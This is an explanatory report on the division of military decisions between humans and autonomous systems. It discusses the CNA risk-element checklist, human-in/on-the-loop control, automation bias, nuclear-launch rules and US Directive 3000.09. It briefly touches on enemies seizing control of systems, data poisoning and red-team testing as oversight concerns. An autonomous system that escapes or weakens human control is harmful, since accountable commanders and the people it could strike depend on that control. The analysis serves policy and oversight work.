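# Which military decisions stay with humans and which can be transferred to autonomous systems

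## What it means to transfer a military decision to a machine

Armed forces use machines that find, follow and strike targets with varying amounts of human involvement. Some air-defence systems sort the objects their radars detect and recommend which to shoot at. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area before diving on a target) steer their own final dive, and planning software ranks courses of action for a commander's staff. These machines make choices that people used to make, and they can choose wrongly. Armed forces that use them have to decide which choices to leave to them.

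In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), who worked at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the US Navy's federally funded research centre, asked what naval planners must consider when separating decision-making capability that "should/must remain with humans" from capability that a force can transfer to an intelligent autonomous system. Such a system is a machine, with or without a body, that uses AI or other autonomy to choose among courses of action. The phrase "should/must" covers both decisions that law or policy keeps with people, however well a machine might perform, and decisions that are lawful to transfer but may still be unwise to transfer.

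Where a transfer is lawful, the commander must judge during planning the risk that the system will make a decision with a bad result nobody intended. This judgment is based on the attributes of the system, the operating environment, friendly forces and the enemy. For example, the commander needs to know whether the system can report its own malfunctions to an operator, whether people or buildings that the law protects from attack will be nearby, whether there are enough operators for the number of systems, and whether the enemy could take control of one. Stumborg and colleagues collected 565 such questions, which they call risk elements, and sorted them into thirteen "dimensions".

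The same three roles come up whenever a military decision is transferred to a machine. The commander has authority over a force, directs it, and decides whether to accept a risk. The operator runs the system or supervises it while it runs. The legal adviser, called the Staff Judge Advocate in US forces, counsels the commander during long-range planning and again just before an operation.

The law of armed conflict is the international law on the conduct of war. It requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), to use force only for a military purpose (military necessity), and to avoid causing unnecessary suffering. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force, and they can be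 stricter than the law.

### Capability and authority

Stumborg and colleagues replaced "ceding decision-making authority" with "transferring decision-making capabilities" in the CNA question because, according to the legal consensus they report, nobody can give a machine authority or responsibility, or hold it accountable. The people who design, build or operate the system remain legally responsible for what it does.

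Capability is the technical ability to select one course of action over another, using criteria that people set in advance. Authority is the right to make that selection on behalf of a state, and it comes with the duty to answer for the result. A computer that picks which of two incoming missiles to intercept first has capability but not authority, because it holds no rank and no court martial can try it.

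A commander who transfers a decision therefore gives up some control over the choice but keeps all of the accountability. Several of the risk elements are meant to make people aware of this. One covers whether the commander has acknowledged to the legal adviser, before letting the system run on its own, that accountability for its actions is unchanged. Another covers what protects against a "moral buffer", the habit of mentally shifting blame for a bad outcome onto the machine.

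Stumborg and colleagues go further and argue that a system can make a decision, even one that bears on distinction or proportionality, without breaching the principle that only humans are accountable, as long as it does not act until a human approves. The approval makes the decision the human's, and the machine becomes a decision aid.

This argument is neat as a statement about legal responsibility, but it explains less about what the approving person is thinking. One of the study's risk elements, whether control amounts to a human "(mindlessly)" pressing a fire button, seems to reflect this difficulty. The argument also doesn't cover systems that act without approval. The study provides for these too, with a question about whether the commander has a checklist to complete before giving up control of a system that can select targets and apply lethal force. With such a system, the human decision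 that matters legally comes earlier, when someone activates it in a particular place for a particular task.

### The decisions inside an attack

The CNA study divides an attack into eleven targeting phases. Each phase involves a decision, and a force can automate any phase. The table lists the phases in the study's order and describes each decision in plain words.

| Targeting phase | What a person or machine has to decide |
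|---|---|
| Search | Where to look, with which sensors, and for how long |
| Detection | Whether a signal comes from a real object or is noise |
| Tracking | Whether successive signals come from the same object, and where it is heading |
| Identification | What the object is, and whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian |
| Cueing | Which other sensor, weapon or person to direct towards it |
| Prioritisation | Which of several objects to deal with first |
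| Selection | Which object to attack |
| Engagement timing | Whether to attack now or wait |
| Terminal guidance | Where the weapon steers in the last stretch |
| Engagement | Whether to go through with the use of force or break off |
| Damage assessment | What the attack hit, and whether to attack again |

Stumborg and colleagues describe this list as generic, and it does not come from official doctrine. They accept that another scheme would work equally well, such as the military sequence "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate", provided everyone involved uses the same one. The order can also vary. With a guided missile, for example, the launch comes before terminal guidance.

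Transferring search and tracking to a machine can lead to harm, even though neither hurts anyone directly, because each phase passes its result to the next. If the system has wrongly identified a civilian aircraft as hostile, the person who selects targets sees a hostile symbol on a screen and may have little reason to doubt it. The study therefore asks whether people who take over in one phase learn which decisions the system made earlier, since they have "inherited" those decisions and must answer for them. For each of the eleven phases, it also asks, among other things, whether the system leaves room for human judgement and whether the accountable person can disable, redirect or recall it.

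Once the decision to attack is divided into parts in this way, the general question of whether "AI" should make it has no useful answer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about military technology as a whole. It sorts military uses of AI into intelligence processing, target recommendation, weapon guidance, swarms, logistics and office work, and argues that criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. For instance, one worry about software that recommends targets to an analyst is that the analyst will defer to it. This worry has no direct counterpart for a munition that has lost its radio link and homes in by itself, because nobody is there to defer. The paper largely sets context aside for reasons of length, though it concedes that the conditions of use usually matter more than the system does to whether a use is permissible.

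### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

Engineers were dividing up automated work decades before CNA did. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-step scale that runs from fully manual work to a machine that decides and acts with no human involved. On the steps in between, the machine may suggest an option, carry it out once a human approves, or carry it out unless a human vetoes it in time. The scale is easy to understand, but it gives a whole system one number, even though most systems automate some parts of a task heavily and others hardly at all.

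*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can set the automation of each function separately, anywhere from manual to fully automatic. The model is meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far, and it starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Stumborg and colleagues prefer the term "degree of autonomy" to "levels", because levels suggest fixed bands on a continuous scale.

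CNA's phases fit fairly well under the four functions. Search, detection and tracking acquire information, though tracking already involves some analysis. Identification and prioritisation analyse it. Selection and engagement timing are part of choosing, and terminal guidance and engagement are part of acting. Cueing is harder to place because it is a small choice made to get better information. Damage assessment starts the cycle again.

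The level of automation can differ between functions within one system. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is a US system that destroys ballistic missiles inside or just outside the atmosphere during the last phase of their flight (Missile Defense Agency, *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)*). Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, rate THAAD's automation as relatively high for the first three functions and low for the fourth, carrying out the action, which a human controls.

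Suppose that two missiles are falling towards an airfield that a THAAD battery defends. The engagement would then go roughly as follows.

1. **Acquiring information.** The radar scans its sector, picks up both objects and follows them. No operator steers the beam.
2. **Analysing it.** Software works out what the objects are, where each will land and which is the more urgent.
3. **Choosing.** The system proposes which missile to intercept first and when to fire. The operator sees the result of this work, and has little time to redo it.
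4. **Acting.** The operator authorises the launch or withholds it.

After the launch, the system operates automatically again. The trade magazine European Security & Defence reports that the radar sends the interceptor updated tracking data until impact, and that the interceptor would reach its maximum range in less than 90 seconds. The low rating for "acting" therefore applies to the launch, not to terminal guidance, which is automatic. A human makes the launch decision, but its quality depends on the machine decisions that come before it.

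Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo would allow very high automation of acquiring and analysing information, particularly where the software is highly reliable. For choices that involve lethal force or safety, they recommend a moderate level of automation, with the operator taking part in the reasoning and making the final decision, because designers can rarely guarantee that a decision aid is right every time. By their own rating, THAAD seems to automate the choice further than this, with human control of the launch as the safeguard. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on what else is flying nearby, because a battery that faces only ballistic missiles has fewer ways to kill the wrong people than one that shares its airspace with friendly jets and airliners.

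### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses three terms based on the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person has selected the target or approved the attack. With a human on the loop, the system can complete the cycle by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without a person's approval or supervision.

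Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, two categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can pick targets and attack them without further operator input.

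Each label is convenient shorthand for a whole weapon, but it doesn't show which of the eleven decisions a human makes. A THAAD crew is in the loop for the launch but largely outside it for identification. With earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, a human flew the weapon for most of the mission and gave up control at the final dive, according to Just Security. Both weapons count as having a human in the loop, although their operators make quite different decisions.

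A label can also describe either what the hardware can do or what its owner allows, and the two often differ. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop because a drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to engage, which would put the human in the loop. The CNA study treats the operator's role as a setting and considers whether the operator can switch between in, on and out of the loop.

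Outsiders have trouble establishing which setting a force used. Russia deployed the V2U munition in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, but Ukraine is at war with Russia. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

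The labels also leave out how much time passes between selection and attack. US policy counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are carrying out the operator's selection or making their own.

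How much thought the human gives to the decision also matters. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues describe the supervisor of an automated system as someone who monitors its processes and can start, change or stop them. Such a supervisor has to know when to step in, which is difficult. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, studied the problem for the US Army after friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defence system in the Iraq war. They point out that armies automate a task because they think the machine does it better than a person, and then expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

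The standard of "positive human control" requires a crew to decide whether to fire through conscious problem-solving rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a crew approves every launch because the display recommends it, there is a human in the loop by the usual definition, but the crew does not meet this standard.

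## The thirteen dimensions and how they were found

The loop labels describe only the operator's place in a weapon's operation, and a commander who has to answer for a system needs to know much more. Stumborg and colleagues tried to write down the rest in 565 questions. They drew the questions from existing literature and did not run trials or investigate accidents, so the quality of the list depends on their choices about what to read, what to delete and how to group what was left.

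### Who paid for the study and why it is public

Two Navy offices sponsored the work: the Office of Naval Research, and the warfare integration branch under the Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Warfighting Requirements and Capabilities. Both had already published plans for autonomous or unmanned systems and wanted tools to carry them out. CNA describes the study as an "independent research effort" in its news release, *Checklist Advances the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That description leaves out who paid for the study, but it is fair to the conclusions, because US procurement rules require a centre of this kind to work objectively and independently, and the sponsors could accept or reject its recommendations.

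The team first set out to give engineers requirements they could build to and commanders a list to work through before an operation. Early on, it noticed that the same list might show the public how much effort the Pentagon puts into using AI legally and ethically, and this became an "equally important motivation". The sponsors agreed to release the report. The team had concluded from its reading that supporters and opponents of military AI often misread one another's statements and intentions, and it hoped that openness would help.

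This second aim calls for some caution because the report's conclusion begins by stating that the Pentagon is committed to using AI ethically, and collecting other people's concerns cannot show whether that is true.

### From 4,641 entries to 565 questions

The sponsors had given the team a draft list of dimensions drawn from discussions among autonomy specialists in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Stumborg and colleagues chose to start from documents instead. They hypothesized that concerns gathered from enough documents would fall into groups that do not overlap and together cover everything.

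They read almost 200 documents, chosen for variety. These included publications by campaign groups that want to ban autonomous weapons, national AI strategies, US targeting doctrine, academic work and material on self-driving cars. They also included documents about software that recognises faces, assesses loan applications or recommends parole. The authors reasoned that a face-recognition program picks one object out of a group for further action, much as a targeting program does, and that such programs were already in use and had done harm. They chose to heavily over-represent Chinese and Russian documents because both countries want to lead the world in AI, have large militaries and differ from most of the other countries sampled in their approach to civil rights. CNA also employs analysts who read both languages.

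Several analysts, working in parallel, extracted 4,641 entries and put them in a spreadsheet. They searched it by keyword and decided by hand which entries repeated one another. They then deleted an entry if:

- it described a concern that autonomy does not introduce, or a safeguard against one;
- it described a concern that autonomy does introduce but that is neither legal nor ethical, or a safeguard against one;
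- nobody could measure it, test it or act on it.

If an entry contained more than one idea, they split it.

The team seems to have applied these rules loosely. The final set includes a question about whether the system can consult a current list of protected sites, though an out-of-date list endangers a hospital whether a pilot or a machine relies on it. Another question, about whether the system's decisions can overwhelm the enemy's decision-making, concerns military advantage, not law or ethics. The team probably kept it because a commander needs to know the advantage to judge whether the risk is worth taking.

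To form the dimensions, the team proposed some groups, sorted entries into them, added groups for the leftovers and repeated the process. They had contracts and checklists in mind, so the number thirteen partly reflects what would be convenient to use. The team nevertheless argues that because there are thirteen dimensions and not just two, human judgement and human control are not enough to deal with the risks, even together. The number cannot show this, since another team could have sorted the same questions into five groups or thirty. The content of the questions is better support for the argument, because many of them, such as those about who repaired the computer hardware, have little to do with judgement or control during an attack.

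Stumborg and colleagues refused to rank the questions by importance because importance depends on the operation, and a ranking that suits a submarine hunt might be wrong for fighting in a city. Ranking by how often each concern appears in the literature, the obvious objective measure, would also mislead. Only two of the documents dealt with whether a system can recognise an act of surrender, although this clearly matters in many operations. The four principles of the law of armed conflict came up repeatedly, but each time the document was restating the same law.

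In the last step, Pentagon specialists from organisations that build, review, test or first introduce such systems reviewed the list. The team adopted their comments where it could and rejected some that fell outside the study's scope. Some reviewers objected to questions that contradicted their own organisation's position. The team kept those questions, on the grounds that it was collecting concerns from people who disagree and had no authority to settle the disagreement. This protected the list from institutional pressure, but the review was still one-sided. Campaign groups contributed through their publications, and the study describes no step at which they could check whether the team had represented their concerns fairly.

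The appendix contains 565 questions, but the abstract on the standard documentation page at the front of the report gives 559. That abstract otherwise almost matches the main one, so the lower figure is probably left over from an earlier draft.

### The list

The table lists the thirteen dimensions in the study's order, with the number of questions in each. The last column shows whether each dimension mainly concerns the system, the operating environment, friendly forces or the enemy, which are the four subjects in the study's planning question. Stumborg and colleagues did not sort the dimensions this way, and several could fit more than one subject.

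| Dimension | What it is meant to ensure | Questions | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard semantics and concepts | Everyone involved uses the same words in the same sense | 12 | Friendly forces |
| 2. Continuity of legal accountability | At every moment, some person is answerable for the system | 36 | Friendly forces |
| 3. Degree of autonomy | People can turn the system's autonomy up or down as conditions change | 15 | System |
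| 4. Necessity of autonomy | The system offers enough advantage over a non-autonomous alternative to justify its risks | 43 | Friendly forces |
| 5. Command and control | The commander can keep control, hand it over safely and regain it after a loss | 54 | Friendly forces |
| 6. Presence of persons and objects protected from the use of force | The system can identify people and things it must not attack | 98 | Environment |
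| 7. Pre-operational audit logs | Records show where the data, software and hardware came from and who changed them | 53 | System |
| 8. Operational audit logs | Records show what the system sensed and did, and who commanded it | 49 | System |
| 9. Human-machine teaming | The division of work makes use of human judgement | 42 | Friendly forces |
| 10. Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests resemble the conditions of use as closely as is practicable | 34 | System |
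| 11. Autonomy training and education | Developers, leaders and operators understand the system well enough to avoid misusing it | 32 | Friendly forces |
| 12. Mission duration and geographic extent | The mission does not run so long or so far that the planning assumptions fail | 19 | Environment |
| 13. Civil and natural rights | Systems other than lethal weapons do not treat people unfairly or infringe their rights | 78 | Environment |

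Sorted this way, 219 questions concern friendly forces, 195 concern the environment and 151 concern the system. No dimension is named after the enemy, although the planning question explicitly includes enemy forces.

Some individual questions do concern the enemy. The command and control dimension covers whether the system can detect an attempt to seize control of it, and the testing dimension covers mock attacks by "red teams" who play the enemy. Poisoned training data and deliberate deception come under training, because the questions concern whether users would recognise them. A planner who wants to know everything an opponent could do to a system therefore has to gather questions from several dimensions. Civil and natural rights is the hardest dimension to place, because it concerns the people a system affects but many of its questions are instructions to developers to look for bias in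 data and software.

### Shared terminology

The first dimension rests on the idea that people can cause an accident by using the same word for different things. Its twelve questions begin with whether the parties have identified the terms that need defining, whether organisations with different doctrine use compatible language, and whether the mission depends on new vocabulary that nobody has agreed yet. Six more concern particular terms:

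- artificial intelligence, autonomy, "automatic" and related words
- peacetime and wartime status
- degree of autonomy
- realistic operational environment
- training data, input data and feedback data
- the phases of an operation

The last three cover whether everyone uses the same risk management framework, technical standards and measurements.

A difference in wording can create physical danger. Suppose an engineer uses "selection" to mean choosing a type of target, such as tanks, while the commander takes it to mean choosing one particular tank. The engineer can truthfully assure the commander that a human makes every selection. Although the software works as designed, the commander then unknowingly sends out a weapon that chooses individual tanks by itself.

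Agreeing on definitions is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. When Stumborg and colleagues wrote, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms had no entry for AI or autonomy. Stumborg had earlier helped write a lexicon for improvised explosive devices, which the United Nations Mine Action Service later published. He concluded from this work that a common vocabulary is hard to agree on, even among people who want the same thing. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, delegates have argued over definitions for years.

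The study therefore proposes that the Pentagon define a vague term by choosing a set of questions from the list, rather than by using other vague terms. A system would meet the definition if it passed those questions. The study's example is "traceable", one of the five AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 (the others are responsible, equitable, reliable and governable). The official definition requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, including "transparent and auditable" methods. Stumborg and colleagues object that people can interpret all four adjectives differently. They suggest calling a system traceable when an engineer can answer "yes" to all 53 questions in the dimension on pre-operational audit logs. Similarly, the questions on civil and natural rights could define "equitable", and the questions on testing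 could define a "realistic" test environment.

People who disagree about whether a system is traceable usually have nothing definite to argue about, but a list of questions lets them point to the one they answer differently. The example doesn't work as written, however, because "yes" is the bad answer to seven of the 53 questions. One is whether the Pentagon acquired the system through waivers that bypass safety policies, and another is whether the system uses open-source training data of absent or suspect origin. The Pentagon would call a system with 53 yeses traceable even though it had bypassed safety rules, ethics rules and testing. Rewording the seven questions would solve this.

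A harder problem is that the principle requires people to understand the system, while the 53 questions are mostly about whether documents exist and who can get at them. A programme could keep perfect records that its operators never read. The study also gives a second version of the example, in which a contracting officer would choose from the 102 questions in both audit-log dimensions. Under that version, a traceable system might also have to record its own actions during a mission, so the new method has already produced two meanings of "traceable".

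The paper partly acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a few of the 53 questions contain subjective words such as "suspect" and that in practice some questions would be mandatory and others optional. The same problem affects its plan to define "realistic" through questions about testing. One of these is whether the simulations were "adequately representative" of the intended environment, which nearly restates the original question.

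### How well the list holds up

The team had expected groups that do not overlap, but some of the dimensions do. "Transfer of command and control" is a heading under both the second and the fifth. One question under the second is whether the system can pass control between authorised people without a gap in accountability, and a very similar question under the fifth is whether it can do so safely and without lapses. The dimension on rights lists "ranking bias" twice, with two different definitions, which is the kind of confusion the first dimension is supposed to prevent. Overlap like this mostly wastes time in a checklist, but it could do more damage in a contract, because a supplier might face two slightly different requirements for the same function.

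Stumborg and colleagues call the list comprehensive, but they also call it a first draft and accept that a very small team could not capture every concern. They expected the list to change as policy and technology changed. The list includes only concerns that people had written down by 2021.

The authors also say that the questions, unlike the dimensions, are measurable and testable. Many are, such as whether a programme has documented how long it keeps its training data, which anyone can check. Others are far from testable. One is whether the system can tell benign intentions from hostile ones, which the authors say would probably take extensive basic research. Another is whether the system might affect the "dictates of public conscience", which is difficult to imagine measuring. A third, about what types of decisions the system may make or delegate, has no yes or no answer.

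Even the clearer questions often need a number that the study does not supply. The study turns a question into a contract requirement by rewriting "Can the system recognise a Red Cross?" as "The system shall recognise a Red Cross". A tester would still have to know at what distance, in what light and with how much mud on the emblem the system must recognise it, and how many errors per thousand attempts are acceptable. The study's main tool for setting priorities separates requirements a system must meet from those that would be nice to have, but it does not define what counts as meeting each one.

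The lack of weights causes a similar problem. Five of the 565 questions concern surrendering troops. A system could fail all five and still have satisfactory answers to the other 560, so a total score would be misleading. According to the paper, users should pick the questions that matter for their own operation, and a passing remark puts threats to human health and safety first. This is a good answer to anyone who wants one ranking for all operations, but it gives less help to a commander who has picked 80 relevant questions and has time to deal with 20.

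The list also treats each question separately, though the risks behind them are often connected. The authors notice that questions under every dimension depend on whether the system can communicate with its operator. If an enemy jams the radio link, the system can no longer report a fault, ask for approval or receive an order to stop. A checklist would record three separate risks, although a single failure causes all of them. Some safeguards also work against each other. For instance, making a system wait for human approval may improve supervision but slow its response to an incoming missile. One question covers this loss of speed, and the authors write that legal and ethical risk must be balanced against operational risk, but the list cannot show that changing one answer alters another.

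The list still works well as a prompt, because it reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, and the paper states plainly that the questions are considerations and that not every system must satisfy them. It works less well as the set of "measurable and testable contractual obligations" that it is also meant to become.

### The six recommendations and their fate

Stumborg and colleagues made six recommendations to the Pentagon:

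1. **Make ethical safeguards a mandatory performance parameter.** A key performance parameter is an attribute that the Pentagon treats as essential when it buys a system. Four were already mandatory for every purchase, and this would be a fifth for intelligent autonomous systems.
2. **Put checklists into doctrine.** The Pentagon would revise its manual on legal support to military operations so that legal advisers use a risk checklist in planning.
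3. **Keep one official list.** A "joint autonomy risk elements list" would start with the 565 questions, and the Pentagon would maintain it in the way it maintains its standard list of military tasks, which it updates every quarter.
4. **Publish that list as far as possible.** Only questions that expose a weakness of US forces would stay restricted or secret.
5. **Define vague terms by choosing questions from the list**, as in the "traceable" example.
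6. **Fund research into the missing capabilities.** Research managers would go through the questions, find those that technology could solve and decide which to pay for first.

The first recommendation comes from the authors' doubts about unenforced policy. They point to the Pentagon's long, unsuccessful attempts to make its own organisations share data. A contract has more force because a supplier who fails to meet a requirement generally isn't paid. The parameter is called "presence of ethical use enablers" because, in the authors' view, a machine cannot be ethical, and a purchase contract can only set requirements for the machine. They want it in addition to the existing legal checks because lawful and ethical use can differ. Their example comes from Paul Scharre, who served with the US Army in Afghanistan. His squad saw a young girl scouting their position for Taliban fighters and did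 not shoot her because they judged that it would have been legal but wrong.

Most of the other recommendations depend on the third, because checklists, contract requirements and definitions would all draw on the official list. Somebody would have to be responsible for that list, settle the objections that CNA lacked the authority to settle, and fix questions like the seven reversed ones.

The study was announced publicly in a CNA news release and a notice from the Naval Postgraduate School. Neither reports that the Pentagon had created the joint list, made the parameter mandatory or revised the legal manual, and both came out too soon after the study to settle what happened later. CNA wrote that the process "could be used" to implement Pentagon policy. The Naval Postgraduate School notice summarises Stumborg and colleagues and adds that Stumborg had described the project at a 2021 meeting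 sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so specialists there knew of it. The study is not binding and does not by itself oblige a commander to use the list.

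## Decisions that law and policy reserve for humans

CNA's questions help a commander weigh risks, but law or policy reserves some decisions for people regardless of the risks. Planners therefore have to ask whether they may transfer a decision before they ask how well a machine would make it.

Law and policy reserve fewer decisions for humans than public debate might suggest. The clearest case is the decision to use nuclear weapons. For conventional weapons, US policy mostly requires a design and review process, and states have argued for more than a decade over whether international law should require more.

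### Nuclear weapons

In 2022, for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political statements without the force of a treaty. Neither provides for inspections, and a later government could abandon either one without breaking international law.

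Biden and Xi spoke only of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the United States, Britain and France also promised human involvement in the work that informs that decision. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning centre, judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. He had no authority to launch, so a rule that covers only the launch decision would allow a machine to replace him.

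Congress included a related principle in the 2025 defence authorisation act, the annual statute that sets US defence policy. Section 1638, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of these safeguards is the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This statement of policy does not by itself forbid anything.

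Guidance that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 set a stricter rule for US agencies. It prohibited them from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance", and this seems to include the prohibition. The public text contains no replacement provision on nuclear weapons, but it provides for a classified annex.

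A statutory ban would be harder to undo. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its draft of the defence act for 2027. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the launch decision by choosing from a list of options that software had drawn up.

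The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office, which summarizes another bill to prohibit AI in nuclear launches, gives the reasoning behind such a ban. It argues that militaries must lay out which decisions stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This reasoning fits nuclear launch better than any other military decision, because the decision hardly ever arises, a mistake could kill millions of people, and deciding a few seconds sooner would usually gain little. A few strategists have argued for automatic retaliation, because an enemy who expects to kill a country's leaders in a first strike might otherwise expect no response. The commitments of 2022 and 2024 rule this out, which may weaken deterrence but lowers the risk of accidental war.

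### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For other weapons, the main US rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks. The directive lists human error, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

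The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Because this requirement applies to the weapon, a weapon may comply even if its crew approves attacks without thinking. The directive does not define "appropriate", require a person to approve each attack, or ban any type of weapon. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes it as requiring human oversight in the use of autonomous weapons, a common summary that makes the directive sound stricter than it is.

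The directive's main practical demand is a senior review, which a non-exempt autonomous weapon goes through twice:

1. **Before formal development.** The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. They consider, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgement and whether the weapon will stay within the time and area that the commander intends.
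2. **Before fielding.** The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. By now the developers must have shown through realistic tests that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts.

Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from the senior review:

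- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they do not pick new targets after losing contact with the operator
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles therefore needs no senior review, while a drone that searches for tanks by itself does. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it generally does not cover software that only recommends targets.

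The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of these waivers in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the review is, including whether it has ever stopped a dangerous weapon. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

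### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter also says that the speed of war and enemy progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

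The drafters also caution against relying too heavily on AI output. They write that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that forces need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but do not supply any. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war, whatever tools they use.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical. The statement is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The doctrine does not approve any particular weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

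Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Secretary of Defense, now also called the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The memorandum gives few instructions for the new text. The update is to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, while agencies are to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Commanders stay accountable, but the paragraph on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, not lethal force. The only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors disregard it. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A weapon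 that attacks without approval could meet this definition if a supervisor can step in.

Senior officials had already argued for a revision. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports a Senate hearing on 19 May at which Senator Joni Ernst brought up the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which fields uncrewed systems in large numbers. The Pentagon wanted to increase that budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and said policy had to account for "different risk levels".

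Michael's examples were machines that look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of its launch. They illustrate why one rule for all autonomy would be clumsy, but both involve machines that act against objects, so they help little in deciding how to treat weapons that attack people.

Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the speed of the revision. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly-fire incidents. He argued that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause one, because the United States could then lose its access to foreign bases and airspace.

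The deadline was 3 September 2026, and later reporting on Pentagon plans does not show whether the department met it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a new drone warfare headquarters, which the Pentagon wants to begin initial operations by October 2027, but does not mention the directive. The 2023 text remains the best guide to the policy's content, though a newer version may have replaced it.

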